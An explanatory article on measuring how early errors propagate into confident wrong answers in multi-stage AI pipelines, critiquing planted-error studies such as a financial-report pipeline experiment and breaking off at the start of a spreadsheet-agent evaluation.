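# Measuring cascade risk in multi-stage AI pipelines

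## How an early error becomes a confident wrong answer

A multi-stage AI pipeline does a task in successive steps, called stages. Each stage passes its output to the next at a point called a handoff. A stage may be a call to a large language model (LLM), a search, a database query, an ordinary program or a person. Splitting a task this way makes each part easier to build and test. It also lets a mistake in one stage affect later ones, because a later stage often has no other source for the facts it receives.

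Some mistakes stop the run or set off a warning. Others end in a silent failure, which is a wrong final output that the system confidently presents as correct and no check flags. Cascade risk is the probability that an early-stage error leads to a silent failure. It is narrower than the overall error rate, which also counts mistakes that somebody noticed.

### One wrong figure

Suppose an analyst asks a pipeline how fast a company's revenue grew in 2025. Revenue was $400 million in 2024 and $436 million in 2025, so the right answer is 9%. The pipeline has five stages: search, extraction, calculation, writing and review. The search stage returns the annual report and an older press release with preliminary figures. The extraction stage takes the 2025 figure of $426 million from the press release. The calculation stage divides correctly and gets 6.5%. The writing stage writes "Revenue grew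 by 6.5% in 2025". The review stage recomputes the percentage from the two figures in the draft, gets the same result and approves the draft.

Only the extraction went wrong. Every later step worked as designed, and the correct arithmetic makes the wrong figure more believable. The review could not catch the error because it started from the extracted figures and never went back to the annual report. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) say the central difficulty of verifying LLM agents (systems in which a model chooses its own next actions) is that the checker often shares the worker's information. They also borrow three terms from dependable computing. A fault is a possible cause, here the press release among the search results. An error is a deviation in the system's state, here the stored $426 million. A failure is a result that violates what the user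 asked for, here the finished report.

The $426 million figure, which is off by 2.3%, is a marginal error, meaning one small enough, or close enough to a check's limit, to pass the stage where it arises. If the extraction stage rejects any figure more than 25% away from the previous year's, a stray extra zero stops the run but $426 million does not. Economists use "marginal" in an unrelated sense. In that sense, the marginal effect of an early error is how much adding that error alone changes the probability of a wrong final output, and this effect can be large even when the error is marginal in the first sense.

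*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026), a benchmark for tracing faults in databases, describes a similar case. A date shifted by one day makes a table return the previous day's exchange rates. Those rates are used to convert payments into dollars, and the converted amounts feed the revenue table and then a dashboard. No test fails and no program raises an error, but the dashboard shows $124 million instead of $127 million.

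Silent errors can be harder to detect. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, defines a silent error as an incorrect intermediate value, where a tool's output can be wrong even though it has a valid form and raises no exception. A timeout, by contrast, gives the model an error message. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents flagged explicit errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%.

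The remaining vocabulary concerns measurement. The numbers in the right-hand column are made up.

| Term | Meaning | In the revenue example |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of real errors that a check flags | Review flags 5 of 10 wrong reports: 50% |
| Escape probability | Share of real errors present at a check that it fails to flag; one minus the catch rate | Review passes the other 5 of 10: 50% |
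| Survival rate | Share of early errors still present in the final output, flagged or not | 6 of 10 wrong figures reach the final report: 60% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of correct outputs that a check flags as wrong | Review objects to 3 of 100 correct reports: 3% |
| Error injection | Planting a known error at a chosen stage to see where it goes and whether a check catches it | A tester changes $436 million to $426 million after extraction |
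| Threshold | The value of a score at which a system raises an alarm, withholds an answer or calls for review | The system holds back reports with a confidence below 80% |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers; also, fitting a threshold on held-out data (cases not used to build the system) | Of 100 reports with a stated confidence of 90%, 90 are right |
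| Shared failure | A condition that makes several models or checks wrong on the same case at once | Two reviewers both rely on the press release |
| Summary score | One number that combines several measurements of a system | A dashboard shows "reliability: 87" |

### Four probabilities

Cascade risk breaks down into four factors:

cascade risk = P(early error) × P(final output wrong, given the error) × P(no check flags it, given both) × P(stated confidently, given all three)

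The rates in this example are illustrative; no study measured them. Of 100,000 runs, 4,000 (4%) contain an early error. The final output is wrong in 2,400 (60%) of those, while in the other 1,600 a later stage corrects the error or never uses it. The checks flag half of the 2,400 wrong outputs and miss 1,200. Of the missed outputs, 1,080 (90%) state the answer confidently and 120 include a hedge, such as a note that the figure may be preliminary. The cascade risk is therefore 1,080 in 100,000 runs, or 1.08%.

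The confidence factor needs a rule fixed in advance, since "confidently" could mean that the output contains no hedge or that its stated confidence is above some threshold. "Leads to" is a causal claim, but a run can contain an early error and have a wrong final output for some other reason, such as a mistake in the writing stage. The product of the factors counts those runs too. They can be separated out only by comparison with otherwise identical runs that lack the early error, which is the comparison the marginal effect measures.

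The multiplication is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any four events, whether or not they are independent. Replacing a conditional term with an average measured elsewhere, however, does assume independence. Suppose the review stage flags 80% of all wrong reports in a general test, because most of them contain obvious blunders, and so lets 20% escape. Using 20% instead of 50% in the formula gives 432 cases in 100,000 instead of 1,080. This estimate is too low because the errors that reach the review have already passed every earlier stage, so they are harder to catch than average.

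*Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues, 2024) derives this effect exactly for a small pipeline. A classifier looks for vulnerable code, a second tool tries to repair what the classifier finds, and the same classifier then checks the result. If the classifier finds 80% of vulnerable samples and the repair tool succeeds half the time, then out of 100 vulnerable samples, the classifier finds 80 and the tool repairs 40 of those. That leaves 60 vulnerable samples, made up of 40 failed repairs and the 20 that the classifier missed. The final check finds 80% of the failed repairs but none of the 20 it missed before, so it catches 32 of the 60, or 53%, compared with 80% on the first pass. With a perfect repair tool, the final catch rate drops to zero, because the only vulnerable samples left are the ones the classifier cannot recognise.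 The model assumes that repairs never break good code and that the classifier repeats all its earlier misses, so results in real pipelines will differ.

The factors also change together when engineers modify the system. If an upgrade to the extraction stage cuts early errors from 4% to 2% by removing exactly the errors that the review would have caught, the escape probability rises from 50% to 100% and the cascade risk stays at 1.08%.

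### The compounding formula

Discussions of pipeline reliability often start from a shorter formula, pⁿ, which gives the chance that all n steps are right when each is right with probability p. Ten steps at 95% give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) use the formula in *GraphFlow* to motivate a workflow system, noting that ten steps at 90% all succeed only about 35% of the time and that reaching 90% overall requires each step to be about 99% reliable. Wang and colleagues calculate that even at 99% per step, the chance that every step is right falls below one half at 69 steps.

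*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the formula's two assumptions, that steps fail independently and that the final answer is right if and only if every step is right.

The share of flawless runs depends heavily on whether errors at different steps are independent. If ten steps are each 95% accurate and all the errors fall in the same runs, because a misread question makes every later step wrong, then 5% of runs are wrong throughout and 95% are flawless. If no run contains more than one error, the errors spread over half the runs and only 50% are flawless. The same step accuracy is therefore consistent with any share of flawless runs between 50% and 95%.

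Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) make a related point about clustered errors in *Toward Epistemic Stability* and call the formula an "intuition pump" rather than a precise bound. They add that clustering can also push the true figure below pⁿ. That seems right only if p comes from testing each step in isolation and the steps do worse inside the pipeline. Later errors that follow from an earlier one cannot by themselves reduce the number of flawless runs, because the run already had an error.

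*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses the chain rule to express overall success exactly, as the product of each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. In practice, people usually fill in the formula with accuracies measured separately for each step, and the resulting prediction can be far from the measured success rate. *Planner-as-Router* (2026), a study of how to assign models to the steps of a workflow, compared predicted and measured success in a small pilot. For a set-up that used only top-tier models, the separate accuracies predicted 43.1% success, but the measured figure was 27.8%. For one that mixed in cheaper models, the prediction was 77.5% and the measured figure was 25.0%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the baseline rested on 21 tasks and the comparison had an acknowledged confound.

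The other assumption fails when a later stage corrects an error. In the revenue example, a writing stage with access to the annual report might replace $426 million with $436 million, making the answer right despite the earlier mistake. Recovery is common but harder than getting it right the first time. Wang and colleagues cite figures for a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that difference.

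Even where both assumptions hold, pⁿ is the chance that a run has no errors, not the chance that an error leads to a wrong final answer. In the ten-step example, the 40% of runs with an error include those where a search times out, a program crashes or a reviewer sends back a wrong figure. A pipeline that halts at every error can have the same pⁿ as one that hides every error. A completion rate, by contrast, counts a run as a success even if it finishes with a wrong result. Morris and colleagues report that 97.08% of 8,728 workflow runs at three clinical sites finished, but this doesn't show how many gave correct results.

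In a small model from Wang and colleagues, a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. With illustrative values, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run fails for good with probability 5% or returns to clean with probability r. After 100 steps, about 5% of runs are clean if r is zero, and about 58% are clean if r is 25%. Correction therefore raises the success rate more than tenfold, but about 6% of runs are still contaminated at step 100 in both cases. These runs can become silent failures because they have been neither repaired nor visibly broken.

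### Planted and natural errors

Measuring the four factors requires runs known to contain an early error. Researchers either plant the error or look for errors that arose on their own.

Planting an error deliberately shows whether it causes wrong answers. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran each task twice with the same model, once untouched and once with a single wrong value in the agent's first request to a tool, such as Manchester instead of London. Over 1,085 such pairs and seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, a marginal effect of 22.0 percentage points. Without the untouched runs, the whole 74.5% might have seemed to result from the planted error. The models were mostly older, and the test gave them tool names without the required input formats, so the high starting error rate is weak evidence about current systems.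 The paired method works for any pipeline that can run the same case twice.

Two of the seven models showed almost no effect, but not because they were robust. One of them, Gemini-2.0-Flash, executed no tools in 165 of its 175 runs with a planted error, so there was rarely a request to corrupt. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) handles the same problem by excluding trials in which the planted fault never took effect, which left 1,694 of 1,920 trials.

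Even when the cause of an error is known, measuring its effect requires a reliable answer key. Gurram scored the runs by recomputing the correct tool results. When a panel of three LLM judges scored the same pairs, the measured effect fell from 22.0 points to 2.5, and a crude text match gave −3.2. The judges were given only stored references such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describe the task but do not contain the answer. They marked most answers wrong in both versions and so missed most of the change.

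A planted error can show that an agent ignored contrary evidence only if the evidence appeared before the agent relied on the error. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,191 runs with planted faults in simulated shops and airline bookings. In one type of fault, the system drops a change to a reservation but still reports success. The agent has evidence against this false report when it answers the customer only if it has already looked up the reservation. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the planted error and contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the first use of the error in only 17 of them, so only those 17 can support a claim that the agent ignored it.

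The larger worry is that planted errors may be unlike real ones. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* creates quiet faults by, among other things, changing a number by 20 to 60 percent. The wrong revenue figure above was off by only 2.3%, so a check that catches the planted errors may well miss it. Kwok and colleagues compared their planted database faults with real incidents. In the first sample, the two groups had no fault types in common, and almost all the real incidents were logic mistakes with no visible symptom. In a larger sample, one model identified the cause in 69% of planted cases and 97% of real ones, while another identified it in 41% of planted cases and 5% of real ones. The three models tested ranked the same on both, but rates measured on planted faults would have greatly underestimated the first model's success on real incidents and greatly overestimated the second's.

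Planted errors can still look natural to a reader. In *CORRECT* (2025), a study of errors in multi-agent systems, people took 47.1% of runs with planted errors for genuine and recognised only 42.3% of the genuine ones, about what guessing would give. This does not show that planted errors occur in natural proportions, or that an automatic check would miss them as often as it misses genuine ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used a stricter comparison on multiplication problems, measuring how likely the planting program was to reproduce a model's own error token for token. That probability was above 15% in 70% of one model's reasoning traces and in 30% of another's.

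The location of an error also affects whether it is caught. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models correct errors presented as somebody else's text but often miss the same errors in their own output. A figure planted in a search result may therefore have a different escape probability from the same figure written by the model. A check can also appear perfect in a test if the tester plants the faults it is designed to find. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a detector that caught 32 of 32 planted silent failures with one model and 21 of 21 with another. The paper explains that this was "by construction", because each fault withheld exactly the tools whose use the detector's rules check.

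Natural failures avoid these problems, but someone then has to establish the right answer and where the run went wrong. Wang and colleagues had an LLM read 95 failed runs and locate the origin of each failure. In 37 of the 88 runs that also had human labels, it placed the origin earlier than the step that people had marked as decisive. The origin and the decisive step are slightly different things, and the study has no second set of human readings to help resolve the disagreement. Because a collection of failures contains no successful runs, it also can't be used to estimate how often early errors occur or how often a pipeline recovers from them.

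### How many runs an estimate needs

Each factor is estimated from a finite number of runs, so it needs a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If a review stage misses 10 of 20 wrong reports, the estimated escape probability is 50%, with an interval from about 30% to 70%. With the other three factors held fixed, the four-factor formula gives a cascade risk from 0.65% to 1.51% across that interval. If the stage misses 200 of 400 wrong reports, the interval for the escape probability narrows to about 45% to 55%.

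If a check misses no errors in a test, its estimated escape rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the true escape probability is p, the chance of seeing no escapes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. The rule of three follows from this. If there are no escapes in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials with no escapes, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Smaller tests provide very little evidence about rare errors. Kaur calculates that 520 trials with no escapes multiply the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 0.77.

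Estimating a rare failure rate takes far more runs than ruling out a common one. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs. On families of school arithmetic problems, they found that failures were concentrated in a few inputs. For one model, 82% of the failures on one problem occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. They sampled such inputs more often and corrected for this afterwards, which reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156.

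The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, and the same clustering undermines that assumption. If 3,000 clean runs come from processing 30 documents 100 times each, they provide a good deal of evidence about those 30 documents but little about the next one. A clean record on one input also doesn't prove that the input is safe. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) treats each prompt as having its own failure probability, which a few clean attempts are not enough to determine.

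Usable trials are even scarcer for cascade risk, because testing the checks requires runs in which an early error has already made the final output wrong. With the illustrative figures above, 2.4% of runs qualify, so a team would need about 125,000 ordinary runs, each with a trusted answer, to collect 3,000 qualifying runs. If the team plants an early error in every run, it needs only about 5,000 runs. It must still take the 4% rate of early errors from records of real work, because it chose the error rate in its own test.

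## A financial-report pipeline with planted errors

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted wrong figures in a pipeline similar to the one in the revenue example and tracked them through to the finished reports. They concluded that errors become harder to detect as they move through the stages, and that checks at the early handoffs are far more valuable than a check at the end. They also estimated an escape probability for each of the three handoffs and multiplied these to predict how many errors get through. Their results are detailed enough to test this method.

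### Four agents and 346 altered figures

The pipeline has four stages, each an LLM with its own instructions. The Researcher extracts figures from companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Analyst computes year-on-year changes and ratios from those figures. The Writer turns the results into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and the Reviewer checks whether the narrative is internally consistent. Each later agent receives only the previous agent's output, so only the Researcher can consult the filings.

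The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of expert-answered questions about company filings. According to *Bad Genius* (2026), which uses the same set, the 150 public questions draw on 84 filings by 32 companies. Singh and Pawar dropped ten that gave them no figures to alter and had a model rewrite the other 140 as longer requests with several parts.

After the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three figures in each output, 346 in all, of which 270 were dollar amounts. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15 to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The program logged every change, so the right value is always known. Singh and Pawar planted no errors at later stages and report no matching runs without planted errors, so the study can't give a marginal effect.

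Two detectors then read the output of every stage. One was GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, with instructions to act as a forensic auditor and flag suspicious claims without access to the correct figures. The other, which Singh and Pawar call the retrieval checker, is an ordinary program that contains no language model. It compares the numbers in the text with the FinanceBench answers, the supporting passages and the Researcher's output before the alteration, and accepts differences of up to 1%. They treat this program as the best that detection could achieve and GPT-4o as the realistic case.

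### From a raw figure to approved prose

In Singh and Pawar's example, Boeing's true cost of goods sold is $63.1 billion and the altered figure is $71.2 billion. The Analyst uses the altered figure to compute a rise of 8.3%. The Writer then describes "significant cost headwinds" and attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer has no filing to check the text against and approves it as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

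A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure is right, the true cost fell by about 4%, so the finished report gets the direction of the change wrong and also gives a cause for a rise that didn't happen.

Singh and Pawar argue that each transformation destroys the claim that a checker could have verified. Their example doesn't quite show this, because the Writer's sentence still contains the $71.2 billion figure, so anyone with the filing could find the mistake. The growth rate takes more work to check because it depends on two figures, and the remark about supply chains takes even more. If the Writer had kept only the growth rate, the original error would have been much harder to find.

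The example also doesn't match the stated method. Going from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion is a 12.8% shift, below the 15% minimum. Either Singh and Pawar invented the example or their description of the alterations is incomplete.

### Detection at each stage

Both detectors found fewer errors in the final report than in the Researcher's output.

| Output of | GPT-4o | Retrieval checker | Either detector |
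|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop comes when the Analyst turns raw figures into changes and ratios, and the Reviewer makes little difference. GPT-4o's rates are hard to interpret because Singh and Pawar give no false-alarm rate for it. A model told to look for suspicious claims could reach a high catch rate by flagging many correct figures as well.

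They also claim that every planted error was detectable at stage 1, but the 97.7% in the table means that both detectors missed eight errors there. The claim seems to come from an appendix that sorts the errors by the stages at which a detector found them. Detectors caught every error in that list at one or more of the four stages, but they missed seven at stage 1 and caught them only later. The list adds up to 344 errors instead of 346, which may explain why it shows seven misses at stage 1 instead of eight.

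The figure for the final stage has a bigger problem, because it may include errors that are no longer in the text. Singh and Pawar describe the 82 errors (23.7%) that neither detector flagged in the Reviewer's output as surviving undetected, but a detector also finds nothing when the wrong number has been left out. A narrative of 300 to 500 words has no room for every number the Researcher extracted, and leaving out a wrong one is harmless if nothing else in the report depends on it.

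The first experiment doesn't show how often this happened. In a later one with no checks in place, only 60.7% of the planted figures were still in the final report. At that rate, 136 of the 346 figures would have been missing, which is more than the 82 undetected errors. So the 82 could be mostly silent failures or include hardly any.

The same doubt applies to the decline in GPT-4o's catch rate. In the later experiment, planted figures were present in 96.8% of cases at stage 1 and 60.7% at stage 4. Dividing GPT-4o's catch rates by those shares gives 74% at stage 1 and 84% at stage 4, so the decline disappears. This calculation is rough because the two experiments used different models (GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) and because GPT-4o may have flagged a growth rate after the planted figure behind it had disappeared. Still, Singh and Pawar attribute the decline to errors becoming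 harder to see, and much of it could instead come from errors dropping out of the text. Reporting the catch rate only for errors still in the text would settle whether the decline is real.

They also tried other models as detectors at stage 1, where the task is easiest. Catch rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All the models did better on percentages (71 to 98%) than on dollar amounts (49 to 86%). Singh and Pawar call the limit structural, because a model can't detect a plausible wrong value by reasoning unless it has the right one to compare it with. That seems correct for an error like the Boeing figure. But catch rates differed by more than 35 points between models, so the limit also seems to depend a good deal on which model does the checking, perhaps because some know more about the companies. Singh and Pawar estimate that Qwen3.5 would catch only 60 to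 65% at stage 4, but they projected this from the declines they had measured, so the estimate has the same problem as those declines.

### Checks at every handoff or only at the end

In the placement experiment, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks. The second had an end check, a program that compared the numbers in the finished report with reference values and tolerated differences of up to 2%. The third ran the same program at all three handoffs, where it marked wrong figures and passed a note with the correction to the next agent. Singh and Pawar call these handoff checks gates.

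| | No checks | End check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors replaced by the correct value | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates cut the number of planted errors in the final reports from 210 to 56. They account for about 27 points of the 54% correction rate in the third row, because 26.6% of errors count as corrected even in the version with no checks. In those cases, the right figure may have appeared a second time in the Researcher's output, where the program had left it alone.

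Singh and Pawar say that the experiment isolates the placement of checks, and they sum up the result as "When you verify matters more than whether you verify." But the end check also differed from the gates in that it could only detect errors, not correct them, and no later agent could act on what it found. Such a check leaves the text unchanged, so the error survival rate should differ from the unchecked pipeline's only by chance. The difference was 2.3 points, or eight errors.

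The survival rate also leaves out the main benefit of an end check. If a wrong report carries a warning, an operator can hold it back, so the failure is not silent. Singh and Pawar list "actionable detection" as 0% for the end check because nothing downstream could use the result. They do not report how many wrong figures the check flagged, which is the number needed to estimate cascade risk.

A fairer comparison would allow the end check to correct the report or send it back. To match the gates, it would have to remove 146 of the 202 wrong figures that remained, or 72%. In the first experiment, a similar retrieval checker found 67.1% of all planted errors at the final stage, so an end check with that detection rate might have come fairly close. The comparison between the two experiments is loose because their models and tolerances differ.

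Checking early is still worthwhile. Replacing $71.2 billion with $63.1 billion in the finished Boeing report would leave the 8.3% rise and the supply chain disruptions in place, and someone would have to rerun the Analyst and the Writer to remove them. Correcting the figure at the first handoff avoids this, and the gates add only about 0.9 seconds in total. The experiment supports correcting errors early, but it can't separate the benefit of the timing from the benefit of being able to correct errors.

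The gates also had reference values, which many deployed systems lack. A company that already had the correct figures in machine-readable form would hardly need an agent to extract them. A second extraction from the filing could substitute for them, but both extractions might get the same table wrong. *Maat* (2026), which also proposes automatic checks at handoffs, acknowledges that they can reject only defects that violate a written rule. A catch rate of 75% is therefore probably optimistic for pipelines without reference values. Small errors would lower it further. Singh and Pawar tested no shifts below 5%, and a gate with a 2% tolerance passes any shift below 2%.

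### Testing the product of escape probabilities

Singh and Pawar model an error as moving through four forms: a raw fact, a derived figure, part of a narrative and finally something invisible. They treat this as a Markov process, meaning that the chance of each move depends only on the current form. The gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of errors, so the escape probabilities at the three handoffs are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. The model multiplies them:

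P(survival) = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the 5.6-point gap to errors that the gates missed because of reformatting, rounding and changes of unit, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B". That can't explain the gap, because they calculated the escape probabilities (24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%) from what the gates actually flagged, which means the probabilities already include those misses.

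The product of the escape probabilities predicts the share of errors that no gate flags, so the right comparison is with that share, not the survival rate. At least one gate flagged 266 of the 346 errors (76.9%), so 80 (23.1%) escaped all three, more than twice the predicted share.

The product would be right if each gate's rate were measured only on the errors that earlier gates had missed. Gate 1 flagged 261 errors and missed 85. If gate 2 had caught 51.7% of those 85, it would have found 44. Gate 3 would have caught about 4 of the remaining 41, leaving 37 errors, the predicted 10.6%. Gates 2 and 3 together actually caught only five of the 85 errors, about 6%.

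The published rates for gates 2 and 3 must therefore be shares of all 346 errors, including those that gate 1 had already flagged. The confidence intervals also support this. Singh and Pawar give an interval of 46.2% to 57.2% for gate 2, which is about as wide as 346 cases would produce. With 85 cases, it would run from roughly 41% to 62%.

So gate 2 flagged 179 errors, but at least 174 of them were repeats. This is not surprising, because all three gates run the same program and so share its failures, like the classifier that runs twice in Mezzi and colleagues' pipeline. The correct calculation uses the conditional rate, 80 out of 85, for the later gates combined:

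P(no gate flags the error) = 0.246 × 0.941 ≈ 23.1%

This result is exact, but it is not a prediction, because the 94.1% comes from the same data. To forecast how a new gate will perform, a team would have to test it on errors that the existing gates miss.

Singh and Pawar's formula also has no term for errors that disappear from the text without a gate catching them. For a pipeline with no gates, it predicts that 100% of errors survive, but the measured rate was 60.7%. The pipeline with gates must also have lost at least 24 errors this way, because 80 errors escaped all the gates and only 56 wrong figures reached the final reports.

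This matters most for gate 3, because much of the argument against late checks depends on its escape probability of 89.3%. Singh and Pawar's counts of wrong figures at each stage seem to conflict with their interpretation of that probability, which is that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery by then.

| | Errors flagged | Share of all 346 errors | Wrong figures in the text it read | Flagged, as a share of those |
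|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 261 | 75.4% | 335 | 78% |
| Gate 2 | 179 | 51.7% | 243 | 74% |
| Gate 3 | 37 | 10.7% | 85 | 44% |

The last column assumes that each flagged figure was among those counted as present. On that assumption, gate 3 missed only 48 wrong figures. The other 261 errors counted as escapes were no longer in the Writer's text, many of them because of the earlier gates. Gate 3's escape probability for errors actually present was about 56%, not 89.3%. It still did worse than the other gates, though the errors left for it to find may have been unusually difficult.

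Singh and Pawar advise teams to prioritize gate 1, which they rate above gates 2 and 3 combined. The data on finding errors support this even more strongly than they suggest, since the later gates found only five new errors. But the later gates may have helped remove errors from the text. The number of planted figures fell by 65% between the Analyst's output and the Writer's with gates, from 243 to 85, compared with 29% without them. Gate 1 had already flagged almost all the errors that gate 2 flagged, so either the second warning helped or the first took effect late. Testing a pipeline with gate 1 alone would show which, but Singh and Pawar did not report such a test.

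They also use the model to predict that a six-agent pipeline with gates would have a survival rate of about 8 to 12%. Two more handoffs at 89.3% would lower the four-agent prediction from 10.6% to 8.5%, which is within that range. But the measured rate for four agents is already higher than predicted, at 16.2%, so there is little reason to trust a longer extrapolation from the same product.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, too. They are calculated as if the 346 errors were independent, but each report contains two or three errors, and many reports cover the same companies. Resampling whole companies would give more accurate intervals.

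### Why the less accurate reports scored higher

An automatic evaluator rated each report's internal consistency from 1 to 5. Reports from the version with an end check averaged 4.44 and those from the version with gates averaged 3.93, even though the end-check reports contained more than three times as many planted errors.

The evaluator had no access to the correct figures, so it could not reward accuracy, but it could detect gaps. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate flagged an error, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent did not supply the correct one. A smooth account of Boeing's rising costs can therefore score higher than an account with a missing number. Singh and Pawar found only one case among 266 interventions in which a gate removed a correct figure by mistake. This is not a false-alarm rate, which would require the number of correct figures the gates inspected.

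They acknowledge that the evaluator could not detect the main benefit of the gates, and they propose a scoring method that checks every figure against the filing before rating the writing. They expect this method to reverse the ranking but have not tested it. In Gurram's experiment, judges without the answers similarly missed most of the harm from planted errors.

The size of the quality loss is uncertain. Reports with an end check scored 0.28 points higher than unchecked ones, but the end check could not change the text, so the difference must have another cause, perhaps ordinary variation between runs. Reports with gates scored only 0.23 points below unchecked ones, so the 0.51-point gap between gated and end-checked reports may overstate the loss. A team that chose a pipeline by this score would still pick the version that left 58.4% of the errors in place.

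### When late errors do more harm

An injection experiment from 2025 seems to contradict the emphasis on early errors. The researchers took correct step-by-step solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, and altered a number or swapped an operator, such as plus for minus. They concluded that errors near the end do more harm than errors near the beginning. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a wrong operator in the last step cut accuracy from 95.75% to 14.95% for four-step solutions and from 98.85% to 29.18% for two-step solutions.

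Those two results both concern the last step, so they compare solutions of different lengths. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, compared early and late errors more directly with the same model. Errors in the first third of a solution left accuracy almost unchanged (60.6% before, 61.2% after), while errors in the last third reduced it to 1.1%. But the last third normally ends with a line such as "The answer is 24", and Garcia's program had altered that line too. On 76 problems that the model solved with or without the line, late errors lowered accuracy by 97 points when the line was there and by 11 points when it wasn't, so the model was mostly copying the stated answer. Larger models do this less often. Given correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-32B repeated the wrong answer only 1% of the time.

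Other problems produce the reverse pattern. Garcia built 60 problems in which the early steps extract quantities from the question and the last steps do not restate the answer. On these, early errors cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, another small model, from 80% to 3%, while late errors cut it only to 70%. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, also found early errors more harmful. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Errors a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. Early errors do more harm partly because the model has more steps left in which to build on them.

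The difficulty of the task mattered more than the position of the error. In Jia and Mu's tests with Gemma-2-9B, altered numbers spoiled 3.9% of answers on GSM8K but 64.5% on harder arithmetic. On easy problems, the model can ignore a wrong step and work out the answer from the question, which stays in view. The Analyst in the financial pipeline can't do this because it never receives the filing. This is probably the main reason an early error can persist in a company report even though a similar error can be harmless in a solution to a school problem.

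The 2025 experiment and the financial study also measure different things. The 2025 experiment varied where the error occurred and recorded how often the answer was wrong, the second of the four factors in cascade risk. Singh and Pawar planted every error at stage 1 and varied the position of the checks, which mainly concerns the third factor, whether a check flags the error. It can be true both that an error in the last step does the most harm and that errors from the first step are best caught early.

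The advice to prioritize gate 1 therefore covers only errors that exist by the first handoff. If the Writer changes $63.1 billion to $61.3 billion, only gate 3 checks the text afterwards, and Singh and Pawar consider that gate not worth running when resources are short.

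## A spreadsheet agent and the errors its checker missed

In July 2026 Leni, a company that makes an AI agent for office work, published an evaluation of its own system. The system checks spreadsheets without the stored correct values that Singh and Pawar's gates relied on. Instead, a separate program recalculates each workbook, and a small model inspects the result. The catch rate covers errors the agent made itself, not planted ones.

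The tasks came from SpreadsheetBench Verified, a set of 400 requests to change or extend a workbook, each with a known correct result. Leni's system got 365 right, or 91.25%.

### Recalculating the workbook

The check is a loop with five steps:

1. The main model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, edits the workbook by running code.
2. LibreOffice, a free office program, recalculates the formulas.
3. The system reads the new values back from the cells.
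4. A small model trained for this job compares them with what the task requires, and either confirms the workbook or flags a problem.
5. After a flag, the main model tries to fix the workbook and the loop starts again.

The recalculation is necessary because code can write a formula into a file without computing its value. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build up reusable skills, describes how these uncomputed formulas break any later check that reads only stored values. Recalculating also exposes formulas whose results differ from what the main model assumed. All six workbooks that Leni's loop repaired had defects that became visible only at this step.

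A formula can also run without an error message and give the wrong result. If a sum of the year's sales stops one row too early, LibreOffice adds the shorter range correctly and the cell shows a plausible number. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), a review of costly spreadsheet mistakes made by people, lists omitted ranges among the common errors. It recommends reconciling subtotals with the final total and comparing the output with an independent source.

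Leni had not yet sorted its missed errors by cause, so its claim that a rule-based comparison would have caught "a large fraction" of them is a guess.

### Forty errors and eight flags

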